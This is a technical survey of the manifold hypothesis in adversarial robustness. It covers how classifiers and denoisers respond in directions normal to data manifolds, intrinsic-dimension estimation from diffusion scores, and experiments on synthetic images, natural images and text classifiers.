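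Their explanation is that in many dimensions most data points lie close to the true boundary between classes, so a small error in the learned boundary affects points near almost every input. They tested it on data from two cubes, one with all coordinates between −10 and 10 and the other with all coordinates between 20 and 40. These data fill a region of the full space, so they have no normal directions. Networks with over 99% accuracy still had errors close to nearly every correctly classified point unless the training set was extremely large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the number of training points needed almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough.

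The experiment shows that such errors don't require off-manifold directions, but it doesn't fit the proposed explanation well. In 100 dimensions, a typical point in the lower cube is about 0.1 from the edge of its own cube and about 208 from the nearest point of the other class. A threshold on the average coordinate separates the cubes and stays at least 50 away from both. Plots of the networks' decisions showed errors near the edge of a cube, so the learned boundary cut through one class's region, far from the other class.

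The starting weights mattered here too. Madan and colleagues took a robust network for the 20-dimensional cubes and repeated its training, changing one source of randomness at a time. The search found errors for 8% of points with new training data, 22% with a new training order, and 99% with new starting weights. On a linear subspace, starting weights matter because the data never change some of them, but that can't explain the result for the cubes, which span every direction.

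Madan and colleagues added 20,000 errors from their search to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions and trained again, but the search still succeeded at every point. Stutz and colleagues did improve accuracy on FONTS by training with on-manifold errors. Their data had at most six continuous factors instead of 100, and they looked for new errors throughout training instead of adding a fixed set. They also judged success by test error, which can fall even if an error remains near every point.

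### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of a classifier's sensitivity normal to the manifold on dSprites, 3D Shapes or a similar rendered dataset. The nearest equivalent is Bordt and colleagues' work on generated digits, where training increased the tangent fraction of the gradient. Retraining with a different random seed changed that fraction only slightly. But the digits came from a trained image generator instead of a renderer, so their ten factors have no simple meaning such as position or angle.

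The measurement would be straightforward on Koulakis and Seibold's version of dSprites if the steps between images were smaller. With four factors and 4,096 pixels, a randomly oriented gradient would have about 99.9% of its squared norm in the normal directions, so the absolute size of the normal part before and after training would again be more useful than its share of the total.

The result would also depend on the blur, because the tangent directions depend on it. 3D Shapes allows a partial check. Changing a wall's hue moves no edges, so the image changes smoothly even when its outlines are sharp. If a classifier's sensitivity to hue stayed the same at every blur while its sensitivity to scale and camera angle varied, the variation would probably come from the edges.

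## Small moving shapes and networks trained to remove noise

No one has yet directly measured the normal sensitivity of classifiers on rendered images, but several groups have come close to doing so for denoisers. A denoiser is a network that takes an image with random noise added and returns the clean image. Diffusion models use a denoiser to generate images, starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

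A classifier trained on clean data is trained only on inputs on the data manifold, while a denoiser is trained almost entirely on inputs off it. If the clean images have five latent factors and 6,400 pixels, on average more than 99.9% of the noise's squared length is normal to the manifold. The denoiser has to remove this normal component, so it learns during training how to respond in the normal directions.

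### The best denoiser on a flat subspace

Suppose the clean data lie on a linear subspace, and each of the d tangent coordinates is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation s. The noisy input is y = x + σz, where x is the clean point, z is standard Gaussian noise in all D coordinates, and σ now stands for the noise level. For such data, the denoiser with the smallest mean squared error multiplies each coordinate by a constant c. In a tangent coordinate, the expected squared error is

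(1 − c)²s² + c²σ²

The first term is the signal the denoiser loses, and the second is the noise it lets through. The sum is smallest at c = s²/(s² + σ²). In a normal coordinate the clean value is always zero, so only c²σ² remains, and the best c is 0.

The Jacobian of the ideal denoiser is therefore s²/(s² + σ²) times P, the projection onto the tangent space. With s = 1, the factor is 0.5 at σ = 1, 0.99 at σ = 0.1 and 0.9999 at σ = 0.01. As the noise falls, the Jacobian approaches P and the total error approaches dσ².

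In He and colleagues' regression on noiseless data, the loss did not depend on the normal weights. Here, a normal response of c adds c²σ² to the loss, so gradient descent reduces the response whatever its starting value. The reduction is slow when σ is small, because the number of steps needed grows as 1/σ², as in He and colleagues' regression with a little noise. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives a similar law for linear denoisers, including deep and convolutional ones, which take longer to learn directions with lower variance.

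### The score points back to the data

The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density, so it points towards more probable inputs. In the flat example, the noisy data have variance s² + σ² along the subspace and σ² perpendicular to it, which gives

score(y) = −(tangent part of y)/(s² + σ²) − (normal part of y)/σ²

At a distance of 0.2 from the subspace, the normal part of the score has length 20 when σ = 0.1 and 2,000 when σ = 0.01, while the tangent part barely changes.

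Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use two identities that connect the score to the ideal denoiser f. One goes back to Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961:

f(y) = y + σ² · score(y)

The other equates the Jacobian of f with the covariance of the clean images that could have produced y, divided by σ². If the clean image cannot vary in some direction, the ideal response in that direction is zero.

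*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proves that the score at a point y near a curved manifold turns towards the nearest point on it as the noise level σ falls. The score is a weighted average of the arrows from y to all points on the manifold, divided by σ². Nearby points have more weight, and at low noise the nearest point has nearly all of it. The proof assumes a smooth, compact manifold on which the data density is smooth and never zero.

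A low-noise denoiser is thus close to a nearest-point projection. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the difference is of order σ². *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) shows that distance from the manifold affects the log density at order 1/σ², while the data's distribution along the manifold affects it only at order 1. A small error in the manifold's position can therefore outweigh what the network has learned about that distribution.

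Even an ideal denoiser has a small normal response where the manifold curves. For data spread evenly around the unit circle, the ideal denoiser sends a point at radius r to a radius of about 1 − σ²/(2r), slightly inside the circle, because it averages over a short arc. The normal response is the derivative of this radius with respect to r, σ²/(2r²), which is 0.005 at r = 1 and σ = 0.1. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) gives a general bound of this kind, of order σ² divided by the square of the reach.

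### Counting the normal directions

Stanczuk and colleagues use their theorem to estimate the intrinsic dimension from a trained network. They take a data point, make 4 × D noisy copies of it at a very low noise level, and compute the network's score at each copy. The singular values of the matrix of these scores measure how strongly the scores extend along each of D perpendicular directions. In the flat example with s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the scores vary about 10,000 times as much in a normal direction as in a tangent one. They find the largest drop between successive singular values and count the values after it as tangent dimensions. They repeat this at many data points and report the largest estimate.

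They tested it on spheres at random orientations in 100 dimensions, on the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), and on two sets of 32 by 32 images. One set shows squares at fixed positions with random brightness, so it lies in a linear subspace. The other shows Gaussian blobs at fixed positions with random widths, which gives a curved manifold. Neither set has moving sharp edges, so both avoid the non-smoothness of many rendered images. The table compares the method with local PCA, which fits a flat piece to neighbouring data points.

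| Dataset | Ambient dimension | Intrinsic dimension | Estimate from the score | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 100 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Sphere | 100 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Curve | 100 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Squares | 1,024 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Squares | 1,024 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Squares | 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Blobs | 1,024 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Blobs | 1,024 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Blobs | 1,024 | 100 | 98 | 18 |

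The spheres are weaker evidence than they look, because a 10-dimensional sphere lies in an 11-dimensional linear subspace. A network that had learned only the subspace would also give an estimate of 11. The curve is a better test because it spans all 100 dimensions and its normal directions change from point to point. The network still identified 99 normal directions.

The method tolerates fairly large errors in the scores. When Stanczuk and colleagues added random errors to the scores for a 25-dimensional sphere, the drop stayed visible until the errors were about half as long as the scores. Very uneven data were a bigger problem, and the estimate for the 10-dimensional sphere fell to 7 when the points were concentrated on one part of it.

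#### A harder benchmark

*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested the method on larger known manifolds. Its mean error was 1.75 on a mixture of flat pieces in 100 dimensions, but 2,171 on a 900-dimensional flat piece in 3,072 dimensions. An estimate of 3,071 would give exactly this error, so the largest drop in singular values apparently came right after the first one, leading the method to count one normal direction instead of 2,172.

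The network had learned far more than that. Osada applied a different method to the same trained network and got a mean error of 11.5. This method counts the eigenvalues of the score's negated Jacobian that fall below about 0.1/σ². The eigenvalues should be near 0 in tangent directions and near 1/σ² in normal ones. This is equivalent to counting the directions in which the denoiser's response is above roughly 0.9.

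A cutoff keeps small errors from adding up over thousands of normal directions. A leftover response of 0.01 in each of 3,000 directions would add 30 to the sum of the denoiser's eigenvalues. FLIPD, an earlier method that uses such a sum, had a mean error of 1,241 on a curved mixture in 3,072 dimensions, compared with 5.2 for Osada's method. But the cutoff also makes the count a poor measure of normal sensitivity, since a normal response of 0.3 would hardly affect it.

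### Discs and leftover ripples

Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the responses directly. Their images show a disc on a plain background and vary in five factors: two for the disc's position and one each for its size, its brightness and the background's brightness. Each image has 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400 in total, so the codimension is 6,395. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, on 100,000 of these images.

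The network has no bias terms, so its output is exactly its Jacobian times its input, for the same reason as in the bias-free networks on concentric spheres. The trained network's Jacobian is approximately symmetric. If we treat it as symmetric, each eigenvector is a pattern of pixels, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the network multiplies that pattern. At low noise, the best denoiser should have five eigenvalues near 1, all others near 0, and a squared error of about 5σ².

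The first five eigenvectors closely matched the tangent space, but others also had eigenvalues well above zero. These other eigenvectors were ripples along the disc's outline and across the background, which no change in the five factors can produce, so the network only partly removes noise with these patterns.

A leftover response of λ in one direction adds λ²σ² to the error. Ten extra directions with a response of 0.5 would add 2.5σ², which is half the ideal error but still tiny compared with the 6,400σ² in the noisy input.

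The gap widened at low noise. The ideal error falls in proportion to σ², but the network's error fell by less, and the number of eigenvalues above zero rose. Kadkhodaie and colleagues connect this with the manifold's curvature. A disc's moving outline can bend the manifold very sharply, so 5σ² may also be too low a target for the error at the noise levels they used.

Two simpler datasets help separate these explanations. One contains a single image at every brightness, which gives a straight ray from the origin, with no curvature or moving edges. A convolutional denoiser trained on it still let ripples through, but its error stayed a constant multiple of the ideal over most of the noise range. The other contains sine waves of varying phase and strength, which form a two-dimensional cone with little curvature, and the ripples appeared there too. The leftover normal response can therefore occur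 without curvature or moving edges, but its growth at low noise might depend on them.

The mix of noise levels in training may contribute. Kadkhodaie and colleagues drew σ from the range 0 to 1. If they drew it evenly, levels below 0.04 made up 4% of the examples but only 0.0064% of the total penalty on a fixed normal response, because that penalty is proportional to σ². A network that adjusts to the noise level can therefore reduce its training loss only slightly by removing the last ripples from nearly clean images.

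The form of the ripples depends on the architecture. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that they come partly from convolutions, whose natural patterns are waves. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further support for this in convolutional U-Nets, but transformers do not appear to share the preference for ripples. This preference can also help when it suits the images. Ripples are a nearly ideal set of patterns for synthetic images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, and on these images Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks came close to the best possible rate of improvement as the noise fell.

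### A blurred spot on a circular orbit

*Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* compares a trained denoiser with an exact tangent space. Its method for medical images relies on the claim that an ideal denoiser can identify the normal part of the noise, because no clean image could account for it, while the tangent part looks like a real change in the image. If one adds many noise samples to the same image and each time subtracts the noise that the network identifies, the remainder should vary only along the tangent space. For Gaussian data on a flat manifold, the remainder's variance in each tangent direction is the square of the factor s²/(s² + σ²).

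The scans can't confirm this because their tangent space is unknown. For example, the uncertainty maps hardly changed with the noise level. The geometry could explain that, but so could a denoiser whose response had saturated, or spatial correlations introduced by the U-Net.

The synthetic images of a single orbiting spot have 1,024 pixels and lie on a one-dimensional manifold, so the codimension is 1,023. A second set, with the same number of pixels, shows two spots that move independently, so its manifold is a curved two-dimensional surface with codimension 1,022. The study trained a small U-Net on each set and measured the variance of the remainder in its leading directions. Alignment is 1 if these directions span the exact tangent space. For random directions, it is about 0.001 with one spot and 0.002 with two.

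| Images | Largest variance | Second | Third | Alignment with the tangent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spot | 0.993 | 0.012 | not reported | 0.9998 |
| Two spots | 1.052 | 0.839 | 0.018 | 0.9967 |

The number of large variances matches the intrinsic dimension in both cases. An artefact of the network would be unlikely to produce large variances along only the correct one or two of 1,024 directions.

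The small second variance for one spot may come from curvature rather than error. Tangent noise moves the ideal output along a curved path, which bends slightly into the normal directions. For a curve with curvature κ, this alone gives a normal variance of about σ²κ²/2. The orbit's curvature is 0.497, so a noise level of about 0.3 would account for the full variance of 0.012.

With two spots, sampling error can explain the 1.052 but not the 0.839. With one spot, the average output should lie slightly towards the inside of the bend, by an amount proportional to σ²κ. The measured shift followed this rule over a wide range of noise levels but was about 17% too large, even when extrapolated to zero noise. According to the study, the network may not be the only cause, since the finite number of noise levels and samples could also contribute.

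The study also moved the starting images off the manifold along a normal. This made the average remainder 4.5 times as long with one spot and 2.8 times as long with two. An ideal denoiser would show an increase too, because it pulls the image back to the manifold and the pull appears in the remainder. But the method assumes that the starting image is on the manifold, and its results on lung scans depended on this. The uncertainty map's correlation with the true error was 0.004 when the researchers filled in the unknown follow-up scan with zeros, and 0.65 when they used the network's own reconstruction instead.

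### Normal errors that training on noise can leave

Putting a denoiser in front of a classifier would give the classifier some of this benefit. By the chain rule, the combined slope along a normal is the classifier's slope along the denoiser's response to that normal. In the 784-dimensional example from the section on linear subspaces, the classifier's normal gradient was 0.69. If the denoiser multiplied every normal displacement by 0.1, the combined normal gradient would be 0.069, with no change to the classifier's weights. An ideal denoiser at low noise would bring it close to zero.

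This applies to small displacements. A larger displacement in one chosen direction is unlike anything in the training noise. At σ = 0.04, the noise on an 80 by 80 image has a typical length of 3.2, but it is spread over 6,400 directions and moves the image by only about 0.04 in each. An adversarial perturbation of length 3.2 along a single normal is 80 standard deviations in that direction, so a low average error at that noise level does not guarantee a low error on the perturbation.

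Training on too few images causes a different error. A finite training set is a collection of isolated points, and every direction at an isolated point is normal. At low enough noise, the denoiser with the smallest training loss therefore returns the nearest training image, suppressing tangent changes as well as normal ones. *Losing dimensions* (2024) shows this happening gradually on a seven-dimensional linear subspace of a 30-dimensional space. With enough data, the Jacobian of the trained score had all seven tangent dimensions. In another run, it had all seven at moderate noise but lost some as the noise fell.

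## Which of these results have been repeated on natural images and text

Nobody knows the tangent space of handwriting, photographs or text, so every test on natural data has to approximate the data manifold. Some studies use principal components, which treat the data as flat, and others use the curved surface that a trained image generator produces. How well the results match those on synthetic data depends heavily on the approximation used and on the result expected by chance.

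### Untouched weights on handwritten digits

He and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier with 98.14% test accuracy and a fully connected first layer, in which every pixel has its own weights. They altered those weights along the direction of least variance and treated the other 783 directions as the data manifold, a flat surface through the average image. Altering the weights had no effect unless the image also moved along the direction of least variance, the only one normal to the manifold.

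Pixels that are always blank almost certainly explain this result. In the 60,000 MNIST training images, 67 of the 784 pixels are always black. At least 67 directions therefore have zero variance, and so does the direction of least variance. The experiment confirms the mechanism at the edges of the image, where the theory for linear subspaces holds exactly. It provides little evidence about the pixels where digits appear. Setting the blank pixels to zero before classification would remove the sensitivity.

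Melamed and colleagues created many more normal directions by projecting the digits onto their 32 leading principal components. The projected images still have 784 pixels but lie exactly on a 32-dimensional subspace. They ran the same test as on random points, and smaller starting weights again increased the distance needed to change the decision, except when the attack stayed within the subspace.

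This extends the result to natural labels and to a natural arrangement of points within the subspace. But the projection also removes real digits' small variance in the other 752 directions, which would have produced a gradient to train the weights along those directions.

Melamed and colleagues also counted how many principal components hold most of the variance. In MNIST, 86 components hold 90% and 153 hold 95%. In CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input coordinates, the counts are 98 and 216. The other 631 directions in MNIST still hold the last 5%, and their average variance is about 1/80 of the average for the leading 153. In CIFAR-10, the corresponding fraction is about 1/250.

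In He and colleagues' regression, the number of steps needed to train the weights on a direction is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction. Weights on an average minor direction would therefore take about 80 times as many steps as weights on an average leading direction in MNIST, and 250 times as many in CIFAR-10. So on unprojected images, most weights on minor directions train slowly rather than staying fixed.

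### Why a convolution can lack untouched directions

Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work. A convolution applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to every patch of the image, so the filter's gradient is a combination of patches rather than of whole images.

If every training image has three pixels, (a, b, 0), with the last always black, a fully connected unit's weight for the third pixel never receives a gradient. A convolutional filter with two weights is applied to the patches (a, b) and (b, 0). If a and b vary, these patches span both dimensions, so training changes both weights. When the third pixel changes from 0 to e, the second patch becomes (b, e), and the filter's response to it changes by e times the second weight, which was trained on the first patch.

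The direction of the third pixel is normal to the data for both networks. The fully connected network's response to it is left over from the starting weights, while the convolutional network's response comes from what the filter learned elsewhere in the image. Smaller starting weights might therefore reduce this response much less in a convolutional network than they did in Melamed and colleagues' experiment.

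Untouched weights can still occur in later layers. A fully connected layer after the convolutions has separate weights for each position. Positions that are always blank give it the same features for every image, so the weights for those positions receive a gradient along only one direction. Networks that average each filter's responses over all positions before the final layer don't have these position-specific weights.

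Vision transformers resemble convolutional networks in this respect. They typically cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and apply the same linear map to each. A colour patch has 768 coordinates, and fine patterns have little variance in photographs, so some weights may train slowly. But each training image contains many patches, so few if any directions are likely to have exactly zero variance.

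Common training choices also change the normal weights:

- Standard MNIST preprocessing subtracts the average brightness and divides by the standard deviation, which turns black into about −0.42. Weights on the blank pixels then receive a gradient, but only in the direction that changes them all equally.
- Randomly shifting the digits during training puts ink on pixels that would otherwise be blank.
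- Weight decay shrinks the weights on blank pixels. Adam leaves them alone but can change weights along oblique normal directions.
- Pretraining replaces random starting weights with weights learned from other data. If a network learns from photographs and then from digits, its response to changes that never occur in digits may come from the photographs.

### Two networks trained on the same digits

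Goldt and colleagues also compared pairs of networks, again sigmoidal with one hidden layer, that learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They used test images as inputs on the manifold and Gaussian noise as inputs away from it, without approximating the manifold itself.

With three or more hidden units, the networks disagreed on test images about as often as either was wrong. Wider networks made fewer errors on digits but disagreed more often on noise. Goldt and colleagues found similar results when they evaluated the networks at their lowest test error instead of at the end of training. The hidden manifold model reproduces this pattern when labels depend only on the latent factors.

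In a further control, they trained a network on the digits to about 5% error and used it to label Gaussian inputs. New pairs of networks trained on those inputs learned the same function. So a function learned from MNIST is simple enough for two networks to agree on everywhere, if the training inputs fill the space.

What remains of the initial weights after training could explain part of the disagreement between sigmoidal networks, whose weights started with a variance of 1. It probably doesn't explain the same behaviour in the ReLU networks in the paper's appendix, because their weights started about a thousand times smaller. Those networks must have learned most of what they disagreed about. The experiment doesn't measure how steep either network is very close to a digit because, as with the hidden manifold model, Gaussian inputs are too far from the data.

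### Attacks on real images

Stutz and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They approximated the manifold around each test image by the flat space through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from an adversarial example to this space was about equal to the length of the perturbation, as it was on their synthetic letters.

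A random perturbation would give nearly the same result. In 784 dimensions, it has an average of 6.4% of its squared length in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so its distance from the subspace is about 97% of its length. As with the synthetic letters, the result is not evidence of unusual sensitivity in the normal directions.

For on-manifold attacks, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each class and let the attack change only the generator's ten latent variables. The attack found errors on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. The changes were often meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These errors were harder to find than those from unrestricted attacks. Some generated images, especially the faces, were unrealistic, so an apparent on-manifold error can be partly an error of the generator.

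#### One number behind three results

Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders. They slightly shifted each number in an image's compressed code, decoded the result and used the changes in the image as tangent directions. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one covered only goldfish and white sharks.

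They then measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay in the tangent space, and how much further an attack had to move when confined to that space. The table shows their average length ratios converted into approximate shares of squared length. The last column gives the factor by which the distance would increase if the decision boundary were flat, 1/√s, where s is the measured tangent share.

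| Dataset | Tangent share, measured | Tangent share by chance | On-manifold distance ÷ unrestricted distance | Same ratio for a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and the difference was slight. On MNIST, the share of the perturbations tangent to the manifold was more than three times what would be expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear classifier already does well on MNIST.

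The distances add little independent evidence, because the measured ratios are close to what the tangent shares imply for a flat boundary. The on-manifold attack had to go up to six times as far, but a gradient in a random direction would give ratios of 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 for the three datasets.

In a third measurement, the tangent part of the perturbation produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the classifier's scores. If the boundary is flat and the perturbation follows the gradient, this percentage equals the tangent share, which was 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%. All three measurements therefore mostly reflect the tangent space's small number of dimensions.

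The autoencoders' reconstruction errors were also larger than the attack perturbations. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks needed perturbations of only about 0.30 and 0.15. If the mean squared errors in the paper are read as averages per pixel, they imply smaller distances of 0.55 and 3.9, which still exceed the perturbations. The tangent directions at the reconstruction may therefore differ from those at the original image.

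Shamir and colleagues tested the clinging phase of the dimpled manifold model on natural images. They trained a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. The distance fell within the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further, as the dimpled manifold model predicts. This result doesn't depend on an autoencoder, but it doesn't show whether the nearest boundary lay in a normal direction.

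#### The risk decomposition

The 2024 paper *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness* tests its bound on MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It again uses an autoencoder as the manifold, and an algorithm finds tangent directions from the autoencoder's derivatives. For the normal risk, it generates many normal vectors and searches along each. The classifiers were ResNet18s, and perturbations had a maximum length of 1.5 on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 0.25 on SVHN.

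| Dataset | Any perturbation | Ordinary error | In-manifold risk | Normal risk | Sum of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.6% | 0.8% | 7.0% | 51.1% | 58.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 98.0% | 5.2% | 10.5% | 86.5% | 102.2% |
| SVHN | 55.0% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 47.8% | 68.2% |

The study couldn't measure the theorem's fourth term, the share of points that pass both tests but lie near a point that fails the normal test. For the bound to hold on MNIST, either this share is at least 26.7% or the searches missed many errors in the tangent or normal directions. On FashionMNIST, the measured terms add up to more than 100%, so any measured risk would satisfy the bound.

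The normal risk is three to eight times the in-manifold risk, which fits the view that most nearby errors lie off the manifold. But the normal space has far more dimensions than the tangent space, and there is no comparison with random tangent spaces of the same size. On MNIST, the normal perturbations mostly changed the background, which includes the blank pixels.

#### Other choices of manifold

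*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) uses both image generators and principal components. In the principal-component version, attacks within the leading components count as on-manifold and attacks within the trailing components count as off-manifold. This makes it easy to limit the length of either kind of attack, but directions in which the data vary slightly are counted as off-manifold.

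Haldar and colleagues avoided estimating a tangent space by padding natural images with grey pixels, which increases the codimension by a known amount. However, padding also changes the inputs' length, the starting weights and the total change an attack can make, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of codimension.

### Generated images with exact tangents

Images produced by a generator lie on a known manifold and keep much of the appearance of natural images. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) controlled the intrinsic dimension of such images through the generator's inputs and found that lower-dimensional images were easier to learn. They studied how well networks generalise, not how networks respond off the manifold.

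Bordt and colleagues measured the gradient on generated digits. Its projection onto the manifold's tangent space averaged 0.31 of its length after ordinary training and 0.68 after adversarial training. The tangent share of its squared length rose from about 10% to 46%, where 1% would be expected by chance. Per dimension, the squared response along the manifold was 11 times that perpendicular to it after ordinary training and about 87 times after adversarial training.

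During ordinary training with Adam, the tangent fraction started at chance, rose quickly in the early steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. It did not fall under adversarial training. Some alignment with the manifold also appeared when the labels were random, so the network can learn part of this alignment from the images alone.

Bordt and colleagues also enlarged the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which raised the number of input coordinates from 1,024 to 65,536 while leaving the ten latent factors unchanged. The tangent fraction fell, but the chance level also fell, from 0.10 to 0.012, so the lower fraction doesn't show whether normal sensitivity changed.

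For CIFAR-10, the classifier was trained on reconstructions of the photographs from an autoencoder with 144 latent numbers. These reconstructions lie exactly on the decoder's surface, so their tangents are exact, but they differ from the original photographs. For the images used in a survey of human judgements, the gradient's tangent fraction averaged 0.27, compared with 0.22 expected by chance, or 7.3% compared with 4.7% in squared length.

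This is slightly above chance, whereas the figure for Shamir and colleagues' perturbations on CIFAR-10 was slightly below it. The two studies used different classifiers and autoencoders, and only one trained its classifier on reconstructions. Small departures from chance on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

#### Gradients that look meaningful to people

The survey asked people to compare two explanations of the same decision about a digit, each a picture of how strongly each pixel affected the output. In 315 of 600 comparisons, they found the explanation with the larger tangent fraction more structured. They chose the other in 143 and had no preference in the rest. The average tangent fractions were close, 0.38 and 0.32, so even a modest difference was visible.

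Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation for why the gradients of robust image classifiers often look like parts of the object instead of noise. If a classifier is more robust to noise off the manifold than along it, its gradient must lie mostly in the tangent space, where changes to an image look realistic. They found this kind of robustness in networks trained with adversarial examples, added noise or a penalty on the gradient's length.

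Gradients were judged for meaningfulness by comparing them with the gradients of a generative model. This measure rose with off-manifold robustness, but training for too much robustness also suppressed useful responses along the manifold and reduced accuracy.

A classifier with a small tangent fraction can still be accurate. Bordt and colleagues built a dataset on which a classifier with no test errors has gradients that lie in the tangent space at about half the points and are perpendicular to it at the other half.

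### What a tangent error of five degrees does

An error in the tangent space moves part of the gradient from one component to the other. Suppose that the gradient at a data point has a tangent part of length 10 and a normal part of length 0.7, and that the estimated tangent is 5° off, in the plane of those two parts. The measured normal part is then

0.7 cos 5° ± 10 sin 5° = 0.70 ± 0.87

The measured normal sensitivity can be too high or too low, depending on which way the estimate tilts. It is 1.57 in one case and 0.17 in the other, while the true value is 0.7. The total length of the gradient is correct in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the error.

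In high codimension, an estimated tangent is more likely to tilt towards an unrelated normal direction. The true normal part (0.7) and the error from the tilt (0.87) are then nearly perpendicular, so their squares add. The measured normal part is about √(0.7² + 0.87²) ≈ 1.12, which is 60% too high.

The size of this error depends on both the network and the approximation. Before training, the tangent part might be only 0.13, as in the earlier 784-dimensional example. A 5° error in the approximation would then add almost nothing, and the measured normal part would be 0.70. If training raises the tangent part to 10 and leaves the normal part unchanged, the measured normal part rises to 1.12, and it would look as if training had made the network more sensitive off the manifold.

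A five-degree error in the tangent plane is not large for images. On Wakin and colleagues' images of a moving disk, halving the blur turned the tangent plane by 26.6°. An autoencoder that blurs fine detail could cause errors of that size, and several autoencoders with the same flaw would give similar tangent planes.

### Text

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) applied the theory of untouched weights to film reviews from IMDB and to scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating tasks on Windows. The classifiers judged whether a review was positive or negative and whether a script was malicious.

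Each review was represented as 500 words with 64 numbers per word, which gives 32,000 input coordinates. Principal components served as a flat approximation of the manifold. The first 4,000 contained 95% of the variance, and the first 6,000 contained essentially all of it. The 6,000 figure may be partly an artefact, because a principal component analysis of n reviews cannot find more than n − 1 directions. Padding short reviews to 500 words also creates coordinates with little variance, much like the margins of a digit image.

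When the data lie on a linear subspace, two networks with independent starting weights should have nearly perpendicular normal gradients. Melamed and Caruana derive a typical cosine of order 1/√(D − d), which is about 0.04 when the codimension D − d is 756. The parts of the gradient that the networks learned from the data should agree much more closely.

Their method uses this difference to explain a classifier's decision:

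- Train several extra copies of the classifier from different starting weights.
- Compute each copy's gradient with respect to the 64 numbers of each word.
- Discard words with unusually long gradients, which the theory associates with normal directions.
- Of the remaining words, select the ten whose gradients agree best across the copies.

In a negative review of an action film, the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral. The method instead selected words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious script, it selected commands that convert downloaded text into a program and run it.

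These examples are encouraging, but there is only one for each dataset, and Melamed and Caruana did not project the gradients onto the principal components to check that the discarded gradients were normal to the data. Agreement between networks is a sensible guide to what they learned whether or not the data lie on a manifold.

The theory also assumes a fully connected first layer. The review classifier was an LSTM, which processes words in order and applies the same input weights to the 64 numbers representing each word. Those weights are trained on every word of every review, much as a convolution filter is trained on every patch of an image. Training may therefore still change all the input weights even if the reviews don't vary in some directions of the 32,000-coordinate input space.

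Other work on text uses an approximate manifold as a defence. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) trains a generator to imitate a language model's embeddings of real text, which are lists of numbers representing the text, and then replaces each new embedding with a nearby one that the generator can produce. Dang and Ma's *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (AAAI 2026) also models the distribution of clean text in embedding space and corrects embeddings that depart from it. Both defences assume that attacks push embeddings off the manifold. Their success would support this assumption, but it wouldn't measure how quickly the classifier's output changes in a direction normal to the manifold.

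### Tests on current models

The tests on natural data mostly use small fully connected networks, convolutional networks such as ResNet18 and ResNet50, and an LSTM. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for a vision transformer or a large language model that includes an estimated tangent space, a chance level and the absolute normal sensitivity before and after training. In the 2026 work, Dang and Ma's defence corrects embeddings, and Salvatore and colleagues' experiment uses noise images, which are far from any photograph.

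The measurement also needs a different definition for language models. Their ordinary inputs are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, so the possible inputs are isolated points with no tangent directions. Someone who can only type text cannot move an input slightly along a normal. They can enter a sequence unlike anything in the training data, but the normal gradient at ordinary text gives little information about how the model will respond to that sequence.
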